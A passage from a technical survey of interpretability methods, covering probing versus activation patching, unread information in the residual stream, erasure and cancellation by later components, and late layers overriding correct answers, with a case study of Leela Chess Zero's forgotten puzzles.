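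The answer changed only when D did. It should have changed with all three donors if the route carried the quotient, and with the last two if it carried B^D. Patching layer 1 alone changed 68% of answers to the donor's, with large differences between the three networks, so information about D travels through more than one layer.

In these prompts, D's digit comes immediately before the output, so its contents can reach the answer only through this route. The null result for N and B is therefore more informative than most single-route results, although it is only a count of exact answers.

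Darade and Thorat conclude only that the quantities that made the step-by-step algorithm look plausible are not the main ones this route carries. They don't claim that the network never computes the quotient. The output positions receive N, B and D, and may combine them much as the formula does. The search that found mostly separate routes for these inputs looked for a small set of attention links that could do the task. Keeping 28% of the links between positions preserved 93.4% accuracy, and 17 of the 18 links found across the three networks appeared in all of them. Other sets of links might also work, and the search doesn't show what the output positions do with the inputs.

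In the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues, blocking a closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Removing the directions for nesting depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task, although a probe's predictions of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67. That alone doesn't show that the networks don't use depth, because the directions for distance also seemed unnecessary until the researchers removed them from the vectors that steer attention.

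### Counting objects in images

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compare probing with patching in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and gives each one a token. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the classifier computes its answer from that token. They trained a 12-layer network to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did without errors.

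They then removed one shape from an image with two. The remaining shape looks the same in both images, so its token can differ only in what attention has brought in from elsewhere. Copying this token from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the model's count from 1 to 2 when done in the middle layers, but had no effect in the final layers. Probes for the count showed almost the opposite pattern.

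| Token | Layers | Accuracy of probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low but rising | Changes the count |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Changes the count |

The architecture partly guarantees the null result for object tokens in the final layers. After the last attention step, nothing at an object's position can reach the CLS token, so the classifier can't use it. The null result for CLS in the middle layers probably occurs because later layers continue to bring in information from the object tokens, which still come from the original image and can correct the patched count. Huang and Chang offer a similar explanation, which they call preliminary.

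The object tokens in the middle layers seem to carry partial information about the count. In one test, the original image had three shapes and the altered one had only a rectangle. Patching the rectangle's token raised the count from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The low accuracy of the probes is consistent with this, but some of their errors may be due to a lack of data, since they were trained on only about 750 images and the activations had 768 dimensions. The patching results come from 20 pairs of images and one trained network.

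### A puzzle solver with two internal states

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level state. In Sudoku, a probe on the final high-level state predicted with 88% accuracy whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row. But projecting out the directions that the probes had found had very little effect, about the same as projecting out random directions. Zeroing the whole high-level state at every step, however, reduced the share of correct cells by 19 percentage points.

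The removal was probably incomplete, as in Jiang's single-direction deletions, so this information may not be unread. When Rodrigues and Kang trained probes for the same concept with different random seeds, they often found different directions. The average cosine similarity between the directions was about 0.71 in Sudoku, where 1 means identical, and below 0.2 for five of nine maze concepts in the high-level state.

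Some of the probes are also weak evidence that the network represents the concept. One was 82.5% accurate at predicting whether the network's digit for a cell was correct, but the network gets about 82% of cells right, so always guessing "correct" would do about as well. A probe for the digit itself reached 98.9%, which is much stronger evidence.

The researchers also encoded the state with a sparse autoencoder, set some of its features to zero, and decoded the result. Removing the 50 most active features reduced Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones reduced it by 3.4. They take this as a sign that the computation is spread across the state. However, almost 90% of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set would contain mostly features that are rarely active. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the autoencoder's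 imperfect reconstruction. Running the network on the reconstructed state without removing any features would measure that loss.

In mazes, probes on either the low-level or the high-level state could detect whether the path connected start and goal. Replacing the whole low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points at every step tested, but replacing the whole high-level state had little effect until the final step.

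### When the task determines what is read

A network may need a piece of information for one output and not use it for another. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its current one. A probe recovered the pendulum's energy with R² = 1.00, but the network did not need it, because the next state follows from the current angle and velocity. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along the energy direction with the component from another state, the change in the prediction was uncorrelated with the change in energy (correlation −0.01).

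Liao and Cao then trained a new output stage on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. The same replacement now gave a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that whether a network uses a quantity depends on its training objective. Since the original network was frozen, the experiment shows that any later component could use the energy if trained to read it.

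A network can also use a representation on some inputs but not others. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and determines how likely each visible symbol is. Bigram predictions, which use only the latest symbol, could be decoded from the model whether or not a good forecast required more history. When the latest symbol almost revealed the hidden state, patching the bigram representation steered the model nearly as well as patching the best possible estimate of that state, but it had essentially no effect when a good forecast required a longer history.

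In those longer-history sequences, the best estimate of the hidden state was already decodable in the first three layers, but replacing the whole activation there did not steer the prediction. This doesn't prove that the early estimate is unused, because later layers can still attend to the original symbols at earlier positions and rebuild the original estimate from them.

### Why training leaves unread information in place

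The simplest explanation is that training does not push the network to remove unread information. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, the error that training minimises. If nothing downstream reads a direction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream's component along it is zero. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, discourages writing unread information, but the same weights may also be doing something useful.

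Training an image network suppresses some of the information irrelevant to its task, but not all of it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. In an untrained network, probes on the last convolutional layer identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance is 4.3%. After the network was trained to identify one of the letters, probes identified the other less accurately, but still above chance.

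There are also mathematical reasons to expect transformers to preserve information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard assumptions about initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last position. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no matches. The last position's state therefore identifies the whole prompt in principle, including details that are irrelevant to the next token. The theorem explains why this information survives, but it doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could read any particular property from the state, so it doesn't explain why so much of the information is easy to decode.

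Some of the rest may be by-products. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at the output also runs elsewhere. Darade and Thorat suggest this could be why the quotient appears at D's digit, but they did not test it. A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* offers another hypothesis, in which features share neurons. If feature B already drives a neuron close to its maximum, feature A can't raise it much further, so the trace A leaves depends on whether B is present.

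Liao and Cao's results suggest that by-products appear only when a layer has spare dimensions. When they forced the pendulum's state through a layer with only two dimensions, the layer kept the state, but the energy was no longer linearly decodable (R² ≈ 0.003). Quantities that are harder to compute may not appear at all. A network trained to predict how a wave develops encoded the wave's energy poorly (R² = 0.13), while one trained on a target that required the energy encoded it almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

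Some information that appears unread helps predict later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In "pre-caching", the network computes something to help later predictions even though it is useless for the current one. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To separate the two, they trained networks without any learning signal from later positions to earlier ones, which rules out pre-caching. They found clear pre-caching in an artificial task, but ordinary language modelling looked more like breadcrumbs, with pre-caching increasing in larger models. Rofin and colleagues found further evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2, where the features that seemed most likely to come from pre-caching contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five positions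 ahead.

A network may also have to store information before the prompt makes clear what it will need. When a prompt names a person and then asks about them, the tokens of the name can't attend to the question. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that the middle layers encode many attributes at the subject's position, although the prompt asks for only one. Attention from the last position then usually extracts the relevant attribute.

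This selection is imperfect, so attention heads sometimes read irrelevant attributes too. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies heads that extract the same attributes whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Heads like this can put irrelevant attributes of the subject among the model's top few predictions.

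## Contributions that later components erase or cancel

A later component may read a concept and then remove it, as component B does in case (b) of the toy example. Component A then has a direct effect on the output but no total effect. A network may remove information because it is no longer needed, or because lowering one answer's score makes a better answer more likely.

### Why a network might clear its residual stream

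Components only add to the residual stream, so each output stays in the sum until another component writes its negative. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than the components write in total. In GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads write 64 dimensions each, or 9,216 in total, into a stream of 768. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components therefore manage memory, clearing directions that earlier components wrote to so that later ones can reuse them.

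Leftover information could also distort the model's prediction, because the output matrix reads the same stream that the layers use for intermediate results. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) gave small language models two streams, one that layers could erase from and a protected one for the output. These models predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers with 160 and 290 million parameters, so sharing one stream may not hurt prediction much at that size.

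*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer's feedforward layer can erase a stored vector of length 1 from the residual stream by reading it and adding its negative, which leaves zeros in its place. To find out whether trained networks do this, researchers need to measure how much of an earlier component's output remains after later layers.

### The projection ratio

Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, defined a measure called the projection ratio:

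PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the output of an early component and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means b is fully present in the stream, and 0 means the stream no longer extends in b's direction. The table tracks an output b = (2, 1), with ‖b‖² = 5, through a two-dimensional stream.

| Step | Added | Stream a | a · b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the head writes | – | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
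| The head writes b | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 5 | 1 |
| An unrelated component writes | (−2, 4) | (1, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| A later head writes −0.9b | (−1.8, −0.9) | (−0.8, 2.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The ratio falls by 0.9 in the last row because the later head's projection ratio with b is −0.9. Researchers can therefore calculate this ratio for every later component to find which ones removed b. A final ratio near zero doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a component may have copied it to another direction first.

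### A head whose output disappears

Dao and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The same four researchers published a revised version under the same title (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024), and figures here come from that version unless stated otherwise. They checked whether each component's output persisted through the later layers on 300 samples of the model's training text.

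The clearest case was L0H2, head 2 in layer 0 (numbering starts at 0). Its function is uncertain, but it resembles heads that carry information about token positions. The projection ratio rose to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%; above 100%, the heads removed more than L0H2 had written.

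To test whether these six heads were responding to L0H2 or would have written in that direction anyway, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the heads' value inputs. The queries and keys didn't change, so the heads still attended to the same positions. But they almost stopped writing against L0H2, and the projection ratio after layer 2's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. Most of the erasure therefore happens because the heads read L0H2's output and write a negative copy of it.

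This is good evidence of erasure, but it covers only one head in one small model. The researchers' definition of erasure also requires other components to use the output before it is removed, and their experiments don't test whether this happens.

### Why the direct effect is misleading

A component's direct effect does not account for later components that cancel some or all of its output. Suppose the output of head L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top" by 1 logit. If later heads write −0.9 times this output, their direct effect is −0.9 logits, and only 0.1 logits remain in the final scores. The direct effects still sum to the correct total, but a researcher who looks only at L0H2 will credit it with a full logit.

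Janiak and colleagues measured direct effects on the margin between the model's two most likely tokens. They compared L0H2's direct effect with that of the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two were strongly anti-correlated (r = −0.70), and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. In their first version, they also tried the heads' entire output, which gave a correlation of only −0.16. They suggest that these heads also do a lot of unrelated work.

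The researchers then wrote prompts to show how the direct effect could mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". L0H2 had a sizeable direct effect in favour of "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, this effect hardly changed, whereas the direct effects of the other heads that seemed most important changed greatly. The sentence was therefore not the reason L0H2 favoured "bottom". This test alone doesn't show that later components erase the effect, because a constant push towards "bottom" could still reach the output. The projection ratio is the evidence that most of it doesn't.

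Janiak and colleagues recommend measuring direct effects over prompts with many different correct answers, so that spurious contributions average out, and checking the results with activation patching.

### Cancellation that has no particular target

A falling projection ratio doesn't always mean that the network has singled out an output for removal. In many language models, each layer partly cancels what the previous one wrote. Patrawala and colleagues, who reported this in 2025, suggested that layers propose features and the next layer rejects the inappropriate ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, trace most of the cancellation to a simpler cause in gated MLPs, which many recent models use. Each neuron in a gated MLP writes

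φ(g · z) · (u · z) · d

where z is the normalised stream, u is the direction the neuron reads, d is the direction it writes to, and g controls its gate. The function φ is large when the gate is open. When the gate is closed, φ is slightly negative instead of zero. For example, if g · z = −1, a common choice of φ gives −0.27, so a neuron that reads 2 along u writes −0.54 along d. If d points roughly the same way as u, the neuron has subtracted some of what it read.

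Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that closed gates accounted for most or all of the next MLP's cancellation in ten gated models. On average, the MLP removed between 15% and 46% of whatever direction was present. It weakened the previous layer's output even more when that output came from a different token, so the removal was not specific to the layer's actual output. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of φ. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs went from −0.184 to +0.021, which eliminated the cancellation but raised prediction loss by 0.165 nats. The same training without this change left the similarity at −0.170.

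In a gated model, then, if the next layer removes a third of a component's output, that is weak evidence that the removal is specific to that output. Researchers should compare the loss with what happens to random directions and to the same component's output at other tokens. They need many comparisons, because the effect varies widely and the MLP amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions. The loss of L0H2's output has a different cause, since attention heads removed it and GELU-4L has no gated MLPs.

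A neuron's weights can suggest that it removes what it reads, but they don't prove it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 gated models. The median cosine similarity was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones, which suggests that late neurons tend to remove the directions they detect. But one such neuron in OLMo-7B, whose weights should make it remove "again", sometimes reinforced that word when it was a plausible continuation. Here too, the cause was the negative part of φ. Gerstner and Schütze did not ablate these neurons to measure their effect on the output.

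### Heads that suppress copied words

Cancellation can also improve the network's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what L10H7 does on ordinary web text. L10H7 is one of the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a copied name. If the text is "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", because it has already occurred. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

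McDougall and colleagues first checked this mechanism in the head's weights. In a simplified setting where the model predicts a single token, the head attended most strongly to that token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. In 84.7% of cases, a token it attended to was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. The researchers then restricted the head to responding only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only by lowering those tokens' own scores. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, measured by KL divergence.

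In the task with Mary and John, the copied name is the correct answer, so L10H7 lowers the score of "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. The head improves the model's predictions on ordinary text, but a researcher who tested only this task would conclude that it is harmful. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. One of their hypotheses is that the heads prevent overconfidence, since removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

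### Suppression neurons in late layers

Some MLP neurons, called suppression neurons, lower the scores of a small, fixed group of related tokens, such as those containing an opening bracket, and leave most other scores almost unchanged. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found them by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the output matrix, which shows how the neuron changes every token's score. Prediction neurons raise the scores of such a group instead.

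In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layers onwards, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. *Universal Neurons* reports much the same pattern in five Pythia models, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of all the models it examined.

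These neurons are active far more often when the next token does belong to the group they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many prediction and suppression neurons to get a better-calibrated estimate. A negative direct effect on the correct token, like that of the late MLP layers in the Hydra study, therefore doesn't indicate that a component is malfunctioning.

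### Suppression that develops after copying

The balance between copying and suppression can change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracks three Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. Early in training, all three tended to predict the wrong name, the one that occurs twice. At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model predicted the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions on ordinary text were still improving.

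Part of the cause was a group of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the margin by 0.80 in the smallest model, 0.29 in the middle one and 0.38 in the largest. In each fully trained model, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head whose replacement lowered the margin most. This head always attended to the second mention of the repeated name and wrote in a direction that lowers that name's score. The table shows the margin in the fully trained model with and without this head, and the effect of copying the trained head's parameters into the early model.

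| Model | Trained model | Head replaced | Accuracy with head replaced | Early model | Early model with trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 3.790 | 1.131 | 77.7% | −0.753 | 0.849 |
| 410M | 3.093 | 1.337 | 90.0% | −0.702 | 1.876 |
| 1B | 3.226 | 1.634 | 99.3% | −0.543 | 0.984 |

Replacing one head removed between 50% and 70% of the margin, but the models still usually chose the correct name, so other components must also support it. These losses are probably somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose each head because replacing it caused the largest loss. The transplant is separate evidence that the head matters, since it was enough to make the early models prefer the correct name on average.

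The suppressing head was almost inactive in the early models. In the smallest one, it put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name, compared with 93% after training. The early models therefore show how copying affects the answer when this head does little to counteract it.

### Telling cancellation from a backup

An ablation shifts the outputs of cancelling components and backups in the same direction. In the toy example, when A is removed, the canceller stops writing −2 and the backup starts writing +2, so both outputs rise by 2. Measures of self-repair count both changes. When McDougall and colleagues ablated name movers in GPT-2 small, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads. The suppressing heads attend more to a name when the name movers predict it, and lower its score, whereas backup heads attend less to a name that the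 name movers predict, and raise its score when they attend to it.

Removing B alone, while A is still working, shows whether B is a canceller or a backup. If B is a canceller, removing it brings the concept back into the output, and the margin moves in the direction of A's direct effect. If B is a backup, removing it changes nothing, or lowers the margin slightly if B was already contributing. Conditional co-ablation looks for components that become more important once A is removed, so it will not find a canceller. A canceller becomes less important because it has nothing left to cancel, so its growth score is negative.

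This test can fail when several components erase or cancel the same contribution. In GELU-4L, six heads erase L0H2's output, so removing one of them would restore only part of it. Cancelling components can also compensate for one another. In GPT-2 small, ablating L10H7 often makes the other suppressing head suppress more, because more of the copied prediction remains.

Removing a whole head also removes everything else it does. A more precise method is to hide only A's output from the suspected canceller, as in the experiment on L0H2. That experiment restored L0H2's output to the residual stream, but Janiak and colleagues did not report whether the model's predictions changed. Showing that cancellation explains a missing effect requires measuring both the restored output and any change in predictions.

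The researcher must also check that B stops writing −2 once A is removed. If it doesn't, the two contributions merely happen to oppose each other.

### Signals that the network reads before erasing them

A projection ratio near zero at the last layer shows that little of a component's output remains in its original direction, but later components may have used that output before it was erased. Suppose A writes +2, and another component, C, reads this and adds 3 to the margin along a different direction. B then cancels A's output. The final ratio is 0, but removing A at the start would lower the margin by 3.

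*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives a real example of an output that becomes dispensable after another component has read it. In the paper's two-layer transformers, which were trained to sort numbers, the first MLP reads the output of the first attention layer. The researchers deleted that attention output from the stream immediately after the MLP had read it, so no later component received it directly. The networks generally still sorted correctly, because the MLP's output already carried the information needed for the answer. There were several exceptions, including two networks whose second attention layer also used parts of the stream other than the MLP's output.

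Researchers can test whether a network used a signal before erasing it by deleting the signal at two points and comparing the effects. Deleting it as soon as a component has written it prevents anything from reading it, whereas deleting it later lets the components in between read it first. If only the early deletion changes the output, those components used the signal. Nobody has published this comparison for L0H2, so it is still unclear what GELU-4L does with the head's output before erasing it.

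## Correct answers that later layers override

In case (c) of the toy example, a contribution reaches the output in full but the rest of the network outweighs it. This may also happen when a network gives a wrong answer although one of its middle layers favoured the right one. Researchers then often say that the later layers "overrode" the right answer. That claims more than that the answer led at some layer and then lost its lead, and it needs three further pieces of evidence:

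1. The mechanism that finds the right answer in cases the network solves also produces the early lead in the cases it gets wrong. Otherwise the lead may be luck.
2. An identifiable later component reverses the lead.
3. Weakening that component's influence brings the right answer back, and does so more often than it produces right answers that no layer had favoured. An intervention that makes the right kind of answer more likely in general will fix some mistakes whether or not anything was overridden.

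### Forgotten puzzles in Leela Chess Zero

The most thorough study of overriding, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), examined a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and a token position for each of the board's 64 squares. Its policy head outputs a probability for each legal move, and its value head outputs the estimated chances of a win, draw or loss. In real games the engine also searches through possible continuations, but the researchers mainly studied the move the network favours without search.

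The researchers had to adapt the logit lens to get a move from each layer. In most current transformers, passing an intermediate state straight to the output stage is equivalent to setting the output of every later component to zero. Leela's network normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, not just the copy passed to a component, so skipping the later layers would also skip rescaling that the policy head depends on. The researchers therefore set the later components' outputs to zero but kept the normalisation, and applied the policy head to all 64 squares. The resulting moves improve with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 993 for layer 5, 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

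The table shows the probability, in percent, that each layer of the network assigns to three moves in one puzzle. The winning move gives up a rook on g4, and the other two are safer rook moves that don't win.

| Layer | Rook takes on g4 | Rook to f1 | Rook to h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 88.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 13 | 61.0 | 16.9 | 5.0 |
| Output | 12.1 | 40.4 | 23.0 |

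Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the output. They searched about 900,000 puzzles for ones that were difficult for a weaker network and in which the opponent's reply was close to forced. They also required the network to find the rest of the solution when given the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that met the same difficulty criteria.

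The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead of a forcing one. Its training rewards the correct move instead. The policy head learns to match the results of the engine's search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. The network can therefore usually identify the better position once it is on the board. But these estimates come from separate runs on the later positions, so they are not evidence that the network had already found the win when it chose its move. On the puzzle position itself, the value head put the chance of a win at only 21.6% on average, compared with 75.6% after the right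 move.

### Does look-ahead still work in these puzzles?

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues showed that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. They tested only puzzles that the network solves, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated three of those tests on the forgotten puzzles. Two of the tests measure the effect on the right move's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

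The first test was activation patching. The researchers changed the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the right move became much less attractive. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square at a time. Patching the square where the player's next move would land had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as it does in solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles tested, it did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares.

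The second test targeted an attention head in layer 12 that carries information about the player's next move back to the square where the first move lands. A single attention weight controls this transfer. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, setting it to zero affected the right move more than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero. In the third test, probes identified the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean look-ahead works less well on them.

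These results mean that look-ahead still affects the output, but other influences outweigh it. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two moves, the right move had a final probability of 5.8%. This fell to 1.0% when the researchers zeroed that one attention weight, so look-ahead was raising the move's probability. As in case (c), counting only correct answers would have missed this effect.

It is less clear how often look-ahead produced the early lead. In the examples the study traces, early layers favour captures and some middle layers favour checks. Since most of the solutions begin with a capture or a check, these preferences could put the right move first without look-ahead. To test for this, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still led after layer 13. The move lost its lead in 29.9% of them when they zeroed the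 weight in layer 12, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all of the head's other weights. It lost its lead in 44.4% when they zeroed both the layer 12 weight and a similar weight in layer 13 that partly backs it up. These are minimum estimates, because information about future moves can travel by other routes, but they don't establish that most of the early leads depended on look-ahead.

### The last layer and safe play

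The right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Only the final MLP comes after that, so reading the ranking at this point is equivalent to zero-ablating that MLP, and it shows that the MLP moved the right move out of first place in these puzzles. In the rest, the right move had already lost first place.

The table shows what the last layer as a whole does in forgotten and solved puzzles.

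| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of right move after layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of right move in output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Right move ranks first after layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Right move ranks first in output | 0% | 100% |

Some of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the puzzles by the network's final answer, which was bound to make the last layer look harmful in one group and helpful in the other. Reading the move after layer 13 instead would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 of the solved ones, so the last layer is useful overall, even if it often overrides a winning sacrifice.

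To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written measures of king safety, threats and so on from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. They calculated how much each measure would change on average if a layer chose the move:

preference = Σ p(m) · change(m)

Here p(m) is the probability the layer assigns to move m, and change(m) is how much the move raises the measure. On 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and put less weight on attacking.

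The researchers then steered the network against its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They used gradients to find the direction in layer 13's activations that most increases this preference, and shifted every square's activation the opposite way by half the average activation length. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the direction or strength. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

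However, the same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set. The steering makes sacrifices and attacks more attractive in general, which helps because puzzle solutions often depend on them. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that later layers override correct answers, and part of that difference may arise because the network was already closer to solving the forgotten puzzles.

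Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the last layer. The steering therefore worked mainly by changing what the last layer does, not by helping earlier layers find a better solution.

The correct answers to many of these 8,648 puzzles can fairly be called overridden, though probably not all of them. Sandmann and colleagues don't explain how the final MLP implements the preference for safe play. Forgotten puzzles also appear in the other Leela networks they examined, but the causal tests cover only one network.

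### Limits of the logit lens

The logit lens zeroes every later component, which puts the network in a condition that did not occur during training, so the result can be misleading.

Early layers may store information in different coordinates from those that the output stage reads. Suppose an early component represents the answer "Mary" along a direction that a later MLP translates into a higher score for "Mary". Before the translation, the logit lens shows whichever tokens align with that direction, perhaps "John". When the MLP then writes "Mary", it will seem to have overridden "John", although the network never represented "John" as the answer. The lens can also fail to show a correct answer that is present.

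The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by training a translation from each layer's coordinates to those of the final layer. But it is trained to match the network's final output, so it tends to remove the disagreements that researchers studying overriding want to find. Sandmann and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The steady rise in playing strength suggests that their untrained version gives meaningful results, at least in the later layers. In their tests, keeping the constant terms in the later normalisation steps changed the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and the set of forgotten puzzles stayed nearly the same.

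The other problem is that a move can lead for a while without the network having concluded that it is best. In one puzzle that Leela's network solves by sacrificing a knight, a check that loses the queen led with 49% after layer 9, and a rook move led with 52% after layer 12. The knight sacrifice finally won with 88%. It would be odd to say the network decided on the queen check and then overrode it. But the same sequence would have counted as a forgotten solution if the queen check had been the right move and the final answer wrong.

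It is normal for the top-ranked move to change between layers. On ordinary positions, the middle layers' ranking of moves correlated little with the final ranking until about layer 12. In language models, suppression neurons routinely lower the scores of plausible tokens in the last layers, so a late fall in one token's score is also normal.

Checking many layers also creates many chances for a lucky match. The chess study has 15 readings before the output, one for the input and one for each of layers 0 to 13. If each had an independent 5% chance of ranking the right move first by luck, at least one would do so in 54% of puzzles. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but "first at any layer" is still a lenient criterion. A stricter test would require the answer to lead for several layers in a row, and compare how often this happens with how often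 similarly plausible wrong answers take the lead and lose it.

### Counting letters

Halawi and colleagues (2024) found that late layers in language models can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one when the prompt contains false examples. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) conclude that models counting letters often "compute the correct answer internally" and that components in the last layers then suppress it.

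Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families completed prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers split evenly between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same patterns, and instruction-tuned versions mostly scored around 40%.

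Linear probes did much better. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, and at the last token of the word these probes recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. The probes could recover the count whether or not the model then answered correctly.

Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. They argue that the probes can't have memorised the counts, because no word in the test set appeared in the training set. This is a good argument against memorisation, since a probe can't predict random tags for words it has never seen. But it doesn't show that the models computed an answer to the question.

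Information about spelling is useful to a model for many tasks. If its activations record how often each letter occurs in "distribution", a probe can recover the number of i's whatever the prompt asks. A useful control would be to probe for the number of t's when the prompt asks about i's. If that worked equally well, the probes would be detecting stored spelling rather than the result of a count. Datta and colleagues did not report this test, and they did not train the probes on an untrained network.

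The evidence for suppression has a different weakness. The researchers applied the logit lens to prompts that the model got wrong and measured

gap = P(model's answer) − P(correct answer)

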